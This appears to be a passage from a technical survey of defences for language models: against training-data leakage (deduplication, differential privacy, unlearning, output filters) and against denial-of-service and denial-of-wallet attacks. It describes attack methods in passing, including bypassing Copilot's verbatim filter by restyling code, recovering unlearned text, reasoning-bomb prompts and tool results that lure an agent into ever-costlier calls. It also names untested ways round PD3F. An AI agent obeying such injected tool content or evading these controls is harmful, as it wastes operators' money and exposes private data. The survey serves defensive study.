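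Personal data with a fixed format is fairly easy to find. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe preparing 15 trillion tokens for an open model of the same name. They used regular expressions to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. They did not filter mathematical and programming data this way because too many harmless strings there look like personal data. The method misses names, home addresses and diagnoses because they have no fixed format.

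A language model can use context to find personal information in text. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model with public weights that detects and masks such information. A developer still has to decide which names to keep in the training data, because a model trained without any names could not answer questions about historical figures.

Removing some people's data can also expose other people's. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports that removing some email addresses from the training data could make others extractable. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), researchers removed the training examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack and retrained the model. These examples had accounted for most of the risk, so privacy should have improved by a factor of 15. It improved by a factor of only 2, because previously safe examples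 became vulnerable. Developers therefore have to retest the model after each removal.

### Removing duplicates

Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that models rarely generate a passage that occurs only once in their training data, and that the rate at which they generate a passage rises faster than its number of copies. Removing duplicates should therefore prevent much of the leakage.

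The classic trial is *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee and colleagues, 2021). The researchers cleaned C4, a large collection of web text, in two ways. The first method looks for runs of 50 tokens that occur more than once, and it removed about 7% of the tokens. The second looks for pairs of documents that are nearly the same. It measures their similarity *s* as the number of five-word sequences that they share, divided by the number that occur in either. Comparing every pair directly would take far too long, so the method compares short numerical signatures, which flag a pair with probability

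1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance of flagging a pair is about 0.04% at a similarity of 0.5, 30% at 0.7 and 99.5% at 0.8. A slower check then confirms which flagged pairs are near-duplicates. One group of near-duplicates had 250,933 members. Many other near-duplicates were computer-generated pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in city names and dates.

Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the data and had it generate 100,000 samples without a prompt. With the original data, 1.926% of the generated tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing near-duplicates reduced the share to 0.189%, and removing repeated runs of text instead reduced it to 0.138%. The models trained on the reduced data predicted ordinary new text about as well as the original model, and some other text better. However, the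 defence may delete repeated lines that credit an author.

Deduplication was less effective in later tests. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models on passages that had been frequent in the original data. Deduplication helped with passages that had up to about 100 copies, but not with more frequent ones, probably because no method finds every copy. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that deduplication reduced memorisation in the Pythia models only slightly. They trained the deduplicated versions for one and a half passes through the data, so much of the text was used twice, which may have offset the benefit.

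The main weakness of deduplication is that it can miss slightly altered copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten copies of made-up passages in a model's training data and measured how well membership inference could detect the originals. With exact copies, the score was 0.90 out of 1. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered it only to 0.87. A few such changes, spread evenly, are enough to make a search for repeated runs of 50 tokens miss the copies.

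The same problem affects developers who try to remove one particular text, because deleting the exact text does not guarantee that the model can no longer reproduce it. According to *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), a model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even after every training sequence that shares a run of *n* tokens with it has been removed. Cooper and colleagues argue that a near-copy should count as training data in such cases, since the model was trained on the content.

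Developers also put some duplicates back. Hernández-Cano and colleagues included the best programming data twice in the last stage of training, and Google's developers sampled some documents up to seven times for the model VaultGemma. Repeating good data helps when it is scarce, but it encourages memorisation.

### Leaving tokens out of training

Another defence, Goldfish loss, leaves some of the tokens in each passage out of the loss calculation, whereas ordinary training includes them all. The model doesn't learn to predict the omitted tokens, so it has to guess them when it generates the passage. A wrong guess usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the original.

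Training has to skip the same tokens in every copy of a passage, or the model would learn them from another copy. Apertus's developers decided whether to skip each token using a hash, a number calculated from the 50 tokens before it. They skipped about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or 2%.

To test this, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. They then gave the model between 50 and 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it generated with the original. However often a passage had appeared in training, the average similarity was 0.18 out of 1, the same as for passages the model had never seen. But 22 of the 10,672 passages scored 0.7 or more. All came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays and the Bible, which were also on many websites with different line breaks. A single extra token changes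 the hash, so the model learned from one copy what was missing in another.

*Democratizing AI* (2025) reports on a harsher version that skips about half the tokens. In models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, it lowered exact recall to about the level for text the models had not trained on. Recall rose slightly in the larger model, probably because it had memorised some of the Wikipedia text in earlier training.

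The defence protects long passages better than short secrets. If the developer skips 2% of tokens, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain skipped tokens, but a ten-token phone number has about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing none.

### What differential privacy guarantees

The defences so far have no guarantee, and a new attack may defeat them. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in a single record, and let *M* be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

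Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ is a small allowance for failure and can be set far below one in a billion. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states that no later computation on the result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the training data again. The guarantee therefore also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

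Suppose ε is 2, so e^ε is about 7.4, and ignore δ. Let *S* be the event that the finished model outputs a certain ten-digit phone number in reply to a certain prompt. If a model trained without the record would do this by luck once in 10 billion attempts, a model trained with it would do so at most 7.4 times in 10 billion, too rarely for an attacker to extract the number in practice.

The limit on membership inference is less reassuring. With an ε of 2, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 88% sure (7.4/8.4) after studying the model. With an ε of 8, the limit is 99.97%, which hardly restricts the attacker.

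The difference lies in how easy the secret is to guess. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that with an ε of 2, one record can raise a model's probability of producing a passage by as much as 76 percentage points. This can happen only if the passage was fairly likely anyway, for example if its probability rises from 12% to 88%. They also give a rule for how unpredictable a secret must be. If an attacker can make *m* guesses and the developer wants to keep the chance of success below τ, it is enough for the secret to have at least

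ε × log₂ e + log₂(*m*/τ)

bits of unpredictability. With an ε of 2, a thousand guesses and a risk of 1%, this comes to about 19.5 bits. A random phone number has 33 bits and is safe. A four-digit PIN has 13 and is not, although in that case the attacker could guess one PIN in ten without the model.

### Clipping and noise

Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, developed the usual way of training a neural network with this guarantee. Ordinary training takes a batch of records and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would change with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The private version, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) sets out in full, has four steps:

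1. Calculate the gradient *g* separately for each record in the batch.
2. Clip it by multiplying it by min(1, *C*/‖*g*‖), where ‖*g*‖ is its length and *C* is the greatest length allowed.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ*C*.
4. Divide by the number of records in the batch and update the parameters.

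If the clipping limit *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while a gradient of (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. An unusual record that would otherwise have a large effect on the model can then change the total by at most 1. Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, but after averaging them, which does not limit the effect of a single record. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, explains that the noise must be proportional to *C* to hide the effect of a record at that limit.

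The model can still learn what many records have in common despite the noise. VaultGemma's training used a σ of about 0.61, so the noise in each number of the total was typically a little over half the most that one record could contribute. If 10,000 records in the batch push a parameter in the same direction, their combined effect can be many thousands of times the noise. The model can therefore learn grammar, but not a phone number that appears in only one letter.

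Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee. Under the simplest rule, the ε values of all steps add up, so a run of 100,000 steps limited to a total of 2 could use only 0.00002 per step. Abadi and colleagues found a tighter way to calculate the total, which allows less noise for the same guarantee.

Private training takes a lot of computation because it calculates a gradient for every record. It also needs very large batches so that the signal outweighs the noise. The privacy guarantee also depends on correct software, and *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) describes common mistakes in implementing the mathematics.

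### VaultGemma

Developers had often applied differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which leaves the much larger original training set unprotected. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. In the announcement *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) called it the largest open model trained this way. A year later, researchers were still using it as their example of private pre-training.

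The differential-privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, each of which may hold several short documents or part of a long one. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the average batch contained about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised processors. The model therefore trained on about 53 trillion tokens, four times the size of the dataset, which is a lot for such a small model.

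The developers measured memorisation by running the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million samples from the training data. The model never reproduced the ending of a sample, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. All the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison had memorised a detectable amount. The test can miss memorised text, but the mathematical limit does not depend on the test.

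The defence clearly reduced accuracy. In the next table, the first four rows come from the technical report and the last two from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). For that paper, each model wrote encyclopaedia articles, and another language model checked the claims against Wikipedia. All figures are percentages.

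| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the right continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

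Overall, VaultGemma is roughly as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates somewhat how much privacy protection reduces performance, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design. Gemma 2 2B, which used the same data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, got 49.4% of its claims right in the articles on AI and 50.3% in those on science.

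The largest relative loss was in trivia, where a model has to recall particular facts. This agrees with Feldman's theory that limiting memorisation harms performance most on rare cases. Ramesh and colleagues also found that when private models have failed to learn a fact, they spread their probability over more possible tokens and often state something false rather than leaving the fact out.

Private fine-tuning had a smaller but similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles too recent to be in its original training data. In the articles the model wrote about AI, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8. Without fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so at the strictest setting the model apparently learned nothing useful about these subjects.

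### Text that many records share

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each training sequence rather than to each person or fact. Sinha and McKenna explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Providing repeated facts is desirable when the fact is the capital of France, but not when it is an email address copied onto 200 web pages.

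The formula shows how fast the protection weakens. If *k* records contain the same secret, taking it out of the data changes *k* records, and the standard rule multiplies ε by *k*. With an ε of 2, the limit on one guess at a random phone number changes as follows, again ignoring δ:

| Records containing the number | Combined ε | Greatest chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 in 10 billion |
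| 5 | 10 | 2 in a million |
| 10 | 20 | 5% |
| 12 | 24 | no limit |

VaultGemma's developers state that they counted repeated sequences as separate units, so a document sampled seven times has a combined privacy loss (ε) of up to 14. With a dozen copies, this rule of adding up ε no longer rules out any amount of leakage. These are worst cases, and real leakage is probably far lower. Che and colleagues prove that the rule also overstates how much a model can memorise from repeated copies.

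Deduplication therefore works well with differential privacy, because it reduces *k*. A developer can also treat all the text from one user as a single record, which Sinha and McKenna recommend where the data allows it. This is hard to do for web pages, and it would not cover what other people have written about that user.

Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a fact must be repeated for a private model to learn it. They trained a version of GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes through the data. With an ε of 30, the model learned only facts that occurred 60 times per pass. With an ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even after 900 repetitions. The dataset was tiny, so the noise was large compared with the signal. VaultGemma's huge batches should let it learn from fewer repetitions relative to the amount of data.

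### Unlearning

Retraining a large model after every deletion request would be extremely expensive. Unlearning is a cheaper alternative that changes the weights of the finished model. The developer needs one set of text to remove and another to retain. One common method reverses ordinary training on the first set, so that each step makes the unwanted text less probable, and may continue ordinary training on the second to limit the damage to the model. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had never been trained on the unwanted text.

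*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how a model that has unlearned some of its training text tends to recover that text when fine-tuned on harmless data that does not include it. A model that had never seen the text would not do this, so some trace of the text must remain in the weights.

Companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, a step called quantisation, and this can restore text that the model had unlearned. *QUAIL* (2026) explains why. Quantisation to *N* bits rounds each weight to one of about 2*ᴺ* evenly spaced values. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1 and unlearning moves one of them from 0.030 to 0.031. With 4 bits, the values are 0.0125 apart, and both weights round to 0.025, so the change disappears. With 8 bits, the values are less than 0.001 apart and the change survives. Unlearning methods tend to make small changes to protect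 the rest of the model, so rounding can remove them.

Some newer unlearning methods pass this test. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept memorisation low on standard collections of news and books after the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) reports a similar result for another method, although the rounding made the models somewhat less useful. These trials show that unlearning can withstand quantisation, but they don't show that the models no longer contain the text.

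Quantisation may not be the best way to recover unlearned text. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing how the model picks its tokens recovered far more private information than quantisation did, though the paper's decoding method recovered nothing in some settings. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) is a benchmark that combines three attacks: random sampling in place of greedy decoding, prompts that emphasise key words, and quantisation. Its recovery rate is the share of apparently forgotten items that the model answers correctly again after an attack.

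Proving that unlearning has worked is difficult. Auditors usually calculate how probable the text is after its own opening words, but a model may have stored it under a different prompt. Che and colleagues demonstrated this with a model of more than a billion parameters. The model passed the standard audits, yet a single prompt recovered the hidden text word for word. Their result shows that a low probability in one test is poor evidence of deletion, but they assumed a dishonest developer who controlled the training, so it does not show that this happens by accident.

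### Training a model to refuse

A developer can train a model to decline requests for memorised text. One method is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the better one. This training hides memorised text but may not remove it from the model's weights, and researchers have bypassed such refusals on commercial services.

This training can still reduce accidental leakage. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares several defences for models fine-tuned on sensitive documents, including hospital discharge summaries. The best methods reduced direct memorisation of personal data by only about 40%. On a larger model, preference training did much better and hardly affected performance on the task. A hospital may well want that protection against careless use, but the test does not show that the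 model would withstand a determined attacker.

Refusals also hinder honest users. The model may refuse a request for an out-of-copyright poem, for example, because it has no reliable record of which texts it is allowed to repeat.

### Filtering the output

An output filter compares an answer with a list of protected text before the user sees it. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, describes one design that checks each run of *n* tokens as the model generates it. If the run occurs in the training data, the system discards the latest token and generates replacements until the run no longer matches.

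The design uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that can confirm that a run is absent but sometimes gives a false match. Keeping the false-match rate to one in 10,000 takes about 19 bits per entry. A table of 15 trillion different runs would therefore take up about 36 terabytes, and a 500-token answer would still have roughly a 5% chance of a false match. A provider can save space by including only the texts it considers most likely to cause trouble.

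*Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (2024) reports that OpenAI seems to use a filter to block exact copies of texts on a list. Its service blocked certain *New York Times* articles and parts of a documentary film, but not every article that the researchers believed to be in the training data. Replies also slowed down when the filter found a match. An outsider who already has a text can use the blocking and the delay to find out whether it is on the list.

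A filter that blocks exact matches does not stop near-copies. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot, which blocked suggestions that shared about 150 characters with its training data. When the researchers asked for the same code in a slightly different style, such as with other variable names, the model produced memorised code that passed the filter. Copilot sometimes did this even when they had not asked for a different style.

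A developer can make the filter stricter by blocking shorter or approximate matches, but it will then block more quotations and stock phrases. No setting suits every kind of secret, because a phone number is much shorter than 150 characters and a filter that blocked every ten-character match would block too much ordinary text for the model to be useful. Detecting personal data by type is more practical for short secrets, although a detector cannot easily distinguish a private number from a shop's.

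### Older defences and public weights

Differential privacy carries over well from earlier machine-learning security because its guarantee holds whether the model classifies images or generates text. The main new difficulty is deciding what counts as one record, since one person's details may be spread over thousands of web pages.

Query limits, already a defence against model stealing and trial-and-error evasion, only partly protect against training-data extraction. They help with a passage that appears once in 10,000 answers, but not with one that appears in every second answer. Under Che and colleagues' rule, halving the number of guesses lowers the unpredictability a secret needs by only one bit.

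Adversarial training, the best-known defence against evasion, does not address training-data leakage. The developer alters inputs as an attacker would and trains the model to answer them correctly. But an extraction attacker may supply the unaltered first line of a document, and the memorised second line counts as the correct answer under ordinary training. A developer can use similar training to make refusals harder to bypass, but the memorised text remains in the weights.

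Query limits, refusals and filters also offer little protection once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without a filter, query it as often as their hardware allows, and fine-tune it to stop refusing. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assumed that users could reverse any safety training in Apertus, so they removed personal data before training.

A company that runs its own service can withdraw a leaking model or replace its weights. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep trying new attacks on it for years. Differential privacy limits even those later attacks, because its guarantee holds whatever anyone does with the weights, but the developer has to choose it before training begins.

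## Trials of defences against denial of service

Operators try to stop floods of traffic before they reach a language model. A prompt that requires a lot of computation looks like any other request before it reaches the model, so operators have to limit the computation it uses inside the service. Researchers have tested most ways of doing this on only one server at a time.

### Stopping floods at the network edge

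A company that protects against DDoS attacks runs machines at many sites, which all announce the same network address, so each packet goes to a nearby site. This divides a flood among the sites. If 3,000 gigabits per second arrive evenly at 300 sites, each handles 10. Real botnets are less evenly spread, so some sites receive much more than others.

Each site then discards traffic that cannot be legitimate. For example, attackers used unrequested replies from the servers that set computers' clocks against DeepSeek. A chatbot has no use for these replies, so a filter can drop them all.

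Floods of complete web requests are harder to filter because each request may look like a real visitor's. The site can respond with a challenge page, which makes the browser run a small program or the visitor solve a puzzle. Simple attack programs fail this test, but developers' own programs would too, so an API instead requires a valid key with each request.

These defences don't stop a customer who logs in and sends ten very difficult puzzles a minute, because the traffic is tiny and every packet is valid. Spreading the traffic over more sites doesn't help, because the sites pass valid prompts on to the same processors.

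### Counting tokens as well as requests

A cap on requests counts a one-line answer and a 30,000-token answer the same. If each account may send ten requests a minute, a user whose answers average 500 tokens can use 5,000 tokens a minute. The ReasoningBomb puzzles of Liu and colleagues produced an average of 18,759 tokens each, so an attacker under the same cap can use 187,590 tokens a minute, about 38 times as many. To hold the attacker to 5,000 tokens a minute, the service would have to allow only one request every four minutes, which is too slow for a conversation with the chatbot.

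A limit of 20,000 tokens a minute would allow 40 of the ordinary answers but only one of the attacker's. But the service must decide whether to start an answer before it knows how long the answer will be. It can reserve the maximum length in advance, which delays honest users whose answers turn out to be short. Or it can deduct the tokens afterwards, which lets a user exceed the limit by starting several long answers at once.

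Tokens are also an imperfect measure of load. *Equinox* (2025), a paper on scheduling, reports that many short requests and a few long ones can use a processor very differently even if they have the same token total. It adds that a fixed quota of requests per minute wastes capacity at quiet times, when a customer could use more without delaying anyone.

Large providers already combine these limits. In 2025, Anthropic set separate per-minute limits on API customers' requests, input tokens and output tokens. OpenAI limited requests and tokens per minute, and for some models also per day. Both companies applied the limits to a customer's whole organisation, so creating more API keys did not get round them. Both also capped monthly spending and gave higher limits to customers who had paid more.

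### Capping the length of an answer

Liu and colleagues ran their server simulation with four different caps on answer length and an attacker sending 10% of requests.

| Cap on answer, in tokens | Ordinary requests per minute, no attack | Ordinary requests per minute, under attack | Loss | Attacker's share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 9.65 | 6.90 | 28.5% | 27.4% |
| About 8,000 | 8.69 | 5.73 | 34.1% | 43.0% |
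| About 16,000 | 7.89 | 4.36 | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| About 32,000 | 8.52 | 4.28 | 49.8% | 64.3% |

Tighter caps clearly reduced the damage. The exact figures are less reliable, because the results without an attack differ by up to 22% even though the ordinary questions were the same. The attack requests also replaced a tenth of the ordinary ones, so ordinary throughput would have fallen by about 10% even if the attack requests had taken no more work to process.

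Li and colleagues found that only a cap of 128 tokens kept their small, underpowered server stable under the ThinkTrap attack. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference.

The harm that a cap on answer length does to honest users depends on what they ask for. *Breaking the Loop* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 99.7% of the answers in a collection of real chatbot conversations were shorter than 2,000 tokens, so a cap at that length would hardly have affected those users. But on competition mathematics, all ten models tested by Liu and colleagues averaged more than 2,000 tokens per answer, with an average of 11,926 across the models. The cap would cut off many of those answers before the model reached a result.

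A cap also has to cover hidden reasoning. Khan (2026) notes in *Token Budgets* that the ordinary output limit does not cover reasoning tokens on some models, so the customer has to set a separate reasoning budget or effort level. A reasoning budget alone is not enough, because the RolePlay attack mostly lengthened the visible answer.

Gentler methods encourage the model to give shorter answers. Gu and colleagues cite one that cut response length by about 48% by telling the model to reason concisely. Another, which adjusts the model's weights, reduced average reasoning on school arithmetic problems from 741 tokens to 225 with almost no loss of accuracy. These methods save money on ordinary requests but do not guarantee a maximum length. An attacker may be able to remove or contradict the instruction, and a model trained to be brief may still reason at length about an unusual prompt.

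Gu and colleagues prefer budgets that adapt to a question's difficulty over a fixed cap, which may cut off hard but legitimate problems. But ReasoningBomb puzzles are hard for the model, so an adaptive budget might give the attacker the most computation.

### Limiting work before an expensive stage

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit how much work enters a computationally intensive stage, from emission caps, which limit how many results leave it. An emission cap may not reduce the computation in that stage. The clearest example is software that finds objects in pictures.

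Such software first proposes many boxes that might contain an object, then compares overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. In the worst case it compares every pair. One attack raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, which would increase the number of pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million. Allowing only 300 boxes into the comparison limits the number of pairs to 44,850, but keeping only the best 300 after all the comparisons are made does not reduce the computation they require.

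Gu and colleagues use this distinction to reinterpret a test of a defence that had seemed successful. Under four attacks, the software returned between 152 and 300 boxes per picture. When the testers lowered the limit on returned boxes from 300 to 10, it returned 6 to 8, close to the normal number. The test shows that the next stage of the system received less work, but not that the comparisons took less time, because the software applied the limit after them.

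An admission cap worked better in software that tracks objects from one video frame to the next. It cut tracking time under attack from 140 milliseconds to 12.6. But in a different version of the software, an earlier stage had no cap and took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds spent on tracking.

Capping a language model's output tokens also limits the computation spent on decoding, because each token takes one decode step. The cap has to take effect during decoding, since shortening a finished answer saves no computation. It doesn't limit prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, so the service also needs a cap on prompt length.

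Gu and colleagues use the term "work budget" for a limit on the work admitted to one stage of a system. They warn that an attacker can stay within the budget of every stage and still overload the whole system. For example, an agent that makes 200 calls to a model, each capped at 4,000 tokens, can generate 800,000 tokens. The researchers found no defence shown to limit an attack across a whole system.

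### Sharing a server fairly

Many services answer requests in order of arrival, so one customer who sends many long requests can delay everyone else. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) proposed the Virtual Token Counter, a scheduler that counts the tokens each customer has used and serves the customer with the lowest count next.

Suppose an attacker and nine honest customers all want more computation than the server can provide. A fair scheduler gives each of them a tenth. When the honest customers are idle, the attacker can use the whole server, so no capacity is wasted. But the scheduler can only count accounts, not the people behind them, so if the attacker opens 91 accounts and the honest customers have one each, the attacker gets 91% of the server when all of them are busy.

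Li and colleagues tested a scheduler based on this idea on a larger server, which had eight Ascend processors and ran a model with 70 billion parameters. The attacker sent ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. The scheduler paused each request after every 1,024 tokens and moved it behind the other waiting requests.

This kept the service running against one attacker but slowed down honest users with long tasks. An answer of 32,000 tokens would go back to the queue 31 times. The researchers warn that several attackers at once could still congest the queue. Their paper is unclear about what happens to a request after 1,024 tokens. In one passage the scheduler saves the request's state and resumes it later, but in another it ends the request and frees its resources. A paused request that stays in the KV cache still takes up memory that other users may need.

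The Fill and Squeeze attack targets memory. Besides adding processors, Wang and colleagues suggest several defences against it that they did not test. The simplest is a limit on each customer's share of the cache.

Such a quota can also restrict honest users. If the 70-billion-parameter model described earlier has 80 GB free for the cache, and each customer may occupy at most a tenth of that, each can have about 24,000 tokens in memory at once. This stops an attacker with one account from filling the cache, but it also prevents an honest customer from getting a 32,000-token answer.

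Wang and colleagues also suggest letting small requests go ahead of a large one that does not fit in memory. This removes most of the blocking at the front of the queue, although a scheduler that puts too much weight on fairness may delay long requests indefinitely. A provider could also send text to users in larger pieces, which would hide the token timings that the attacker uses to estimate how full the cache is. The attack would be less efficient but still possible.

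### PD3F

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, combined scheduling with a limit on length. Their system, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP, gives each user a reputation that depends on how much their past requests have cost:

1. After each answer, PD3F records the time taken, the peak use of the processor and its memory, and the lengths of the prompt and the answer.
2. It compares the request with ordinary ones in two ways. The consumption index measures how much the request used, and the tendency index measures whether its pattern of use looks normal.
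3. If both indexes are normal, the user's reputation rises. If one is abnormal it falls slightly, and if both are abnormal it falls in proportion to the consumption index.
4. In each round, the server answers the users with the best reputations. Users who have waited a long time regain some of theirs.

The consumption index treats the time *T*, the peak processor use *G* and the answer length *L* as the coordinates of a point, and compares its distance from zero with that of an average ordinary request:

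consumption index = √(*T*² + *G*² + *L*²) / √(*T*₀² + *G*₀² + *L*₀²).

Suppose an ordinary request takes 10 seconds, uses 90% of the processor and produces 500 tokens, while an attack request takes 330 seconds, uses 95% and produces 16,384 tokens. The index is then about 32, almost the same as the ratio of answer lengths, so with these units it mostly measures length.

Reputation also determines how long an answer may become before PD3F intervenes:

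length = minimum + (reputation / starting reputation) × (maximum − minimum).

The minimum limit is twice the average length of an ordinary answer. With an average of 500 tokens and a maximum of 16,384, a user who has lost half their reputation gets 8,692 tokens, and one who has lost all of it gets 1,000. Once an answer reaches the user's limit, PD3F makes the end-of-sequence token more likely, particularly if the answer keeps repeating the same tokens.

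The researchers ran six open models (two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen 2.5 and one of Mistral) on their own servers. They used three kinds of attack and typically simulated ten users with five requests each. In most tests, PD3F completed more than four times as many ordinary requests per second as a server that answered in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as round-robin scheduling, in which users take turns. The largest improvement, nearly 500%, was for the AutoDoS attack. Taking turns probably accounts for a good part of that gain, since PD3F's advantage over round-robin was only about 200%.

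The next table gives requests completed per second. The figures under attack include the attacker's own requests.

| Model | Under attack, order of arrival | Under attack, PD3F | No attack, order of arrival | No attack, PD3F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.63 | 1.64 | 7.27 | 8.54 |
| Llama 70B | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 1.60 | 6.80 | 6.45 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.85 | 1.66 | 5.64 | 6.22 |
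| Qwen 14B | 1.19 | 1.51 | 3.45 | 4.16 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.98 |

The improvement was much smaller on Qwen 72B than on Llama 8B. When there was no attack, PD3F made little difference to most models, but it cut the throughput of Llama 70B by 40%. The paper nevertheless concludes that PD3F preserves normal performance.

The formulas also suggest that attackers could get round the defence in two ways. A new user starts with a full reputation, and PD3F assesses a request only after it has finished, so the first request from every new account can run to the maximum length. An attacker could also keep each answer just short enough to look normal. The researchers tested neither strategy.

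### Detecting runaway answers

An operator could instead detect runaway answers and stop only those. Many of these answers repeat themselves, so Li and colleagues tried a detector that stops an answer if the same four-token sequences recur too often. The server still failed after several dozen ThinkTrap prompts. The attack answers repeated ideas more than exact words, and the detector slowed the server even at the start of the attack.

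Yu and colleagues looked for signs of looping in the model's internal activity. When a model is stuck in a loop, its activity at one token closely resembles its activity at an earlier one. The average similarity rose above 0.95 in looping answers but stayed around 0.85 in ordinary ones. They trained a small network to recognise this similarity from the first 400 tokens of an answer. A check takes about 0.36 milliseconds, much less time than generating a token.

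Across six open models, the detector was right 95% of the time. It caught 83% of runaway answers and wrongly flagged 2.6% of ordinary ones. Results varied a lot between models, and the detector caught only half of the runaway answers from one version of Llama 2.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. Suppose 10,000 answers reach 400 tokens and 100 of them are runaway. At its average detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would stop 83 of the runaway answers and about 256 answers to legitimate users, so about three in four of the users it cut off would be legitimate.

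Prompts that cause coherent reasoning are harder to detect than those that cause loops. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model that judged the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the answer. Together, these detectors flagged every Engorgio and AutoDoS prompt but only 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb prompts. They also flagged 1.1% of legitimate competition problems, so they could barely distinguish ReasoningBomb prompts from legitimate ones.

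### Spending caps and denial of wallet

When a customer pays by the token, an attack can increase the bill without slowing the service. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this kind of attack, called denial of wallet, on agents that use outside tools. The attacker controls what one of these tools returns, such as pages from a document service, and needs no access to the customer's account.

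The cost builds up because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T*, then *N* calls to the model process

*NP* + *N*(*N* − 1)*T*/2

input tokens in total. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 2,000, ten calls process 100,000 tokens and twenty process 400,000. The attacker can return long pages and ask the agent to fetch another one each time.

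In 243 test runs with six families of models, the largest total was 14,293 times the input of the first call. The most expensive session cost $3.40, compared with at most about 2.5 cents for a harmless one. A loss of this size matters only to someone who runs many such sessions.

The researchers' defence checks four things before a tool result goes into the next call: the size of the prompt, how fast it is growing, how many more calls the agent may make, and the total spent. It stopped all 41 replayed attacks under each of three settings. In a small live test, it blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 harmless tasks finish. The live test is more informative because recorded attacks cannot change in response to the defence.

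An agent could avoid the repeated charges by deleting earlier results, but it often needs them. When the researchers deleted old results, the agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. When the researchers compressed the results instead, the agents completed 10 tasks with one provider's model and 11 with another's. Keeping all results in full raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%.

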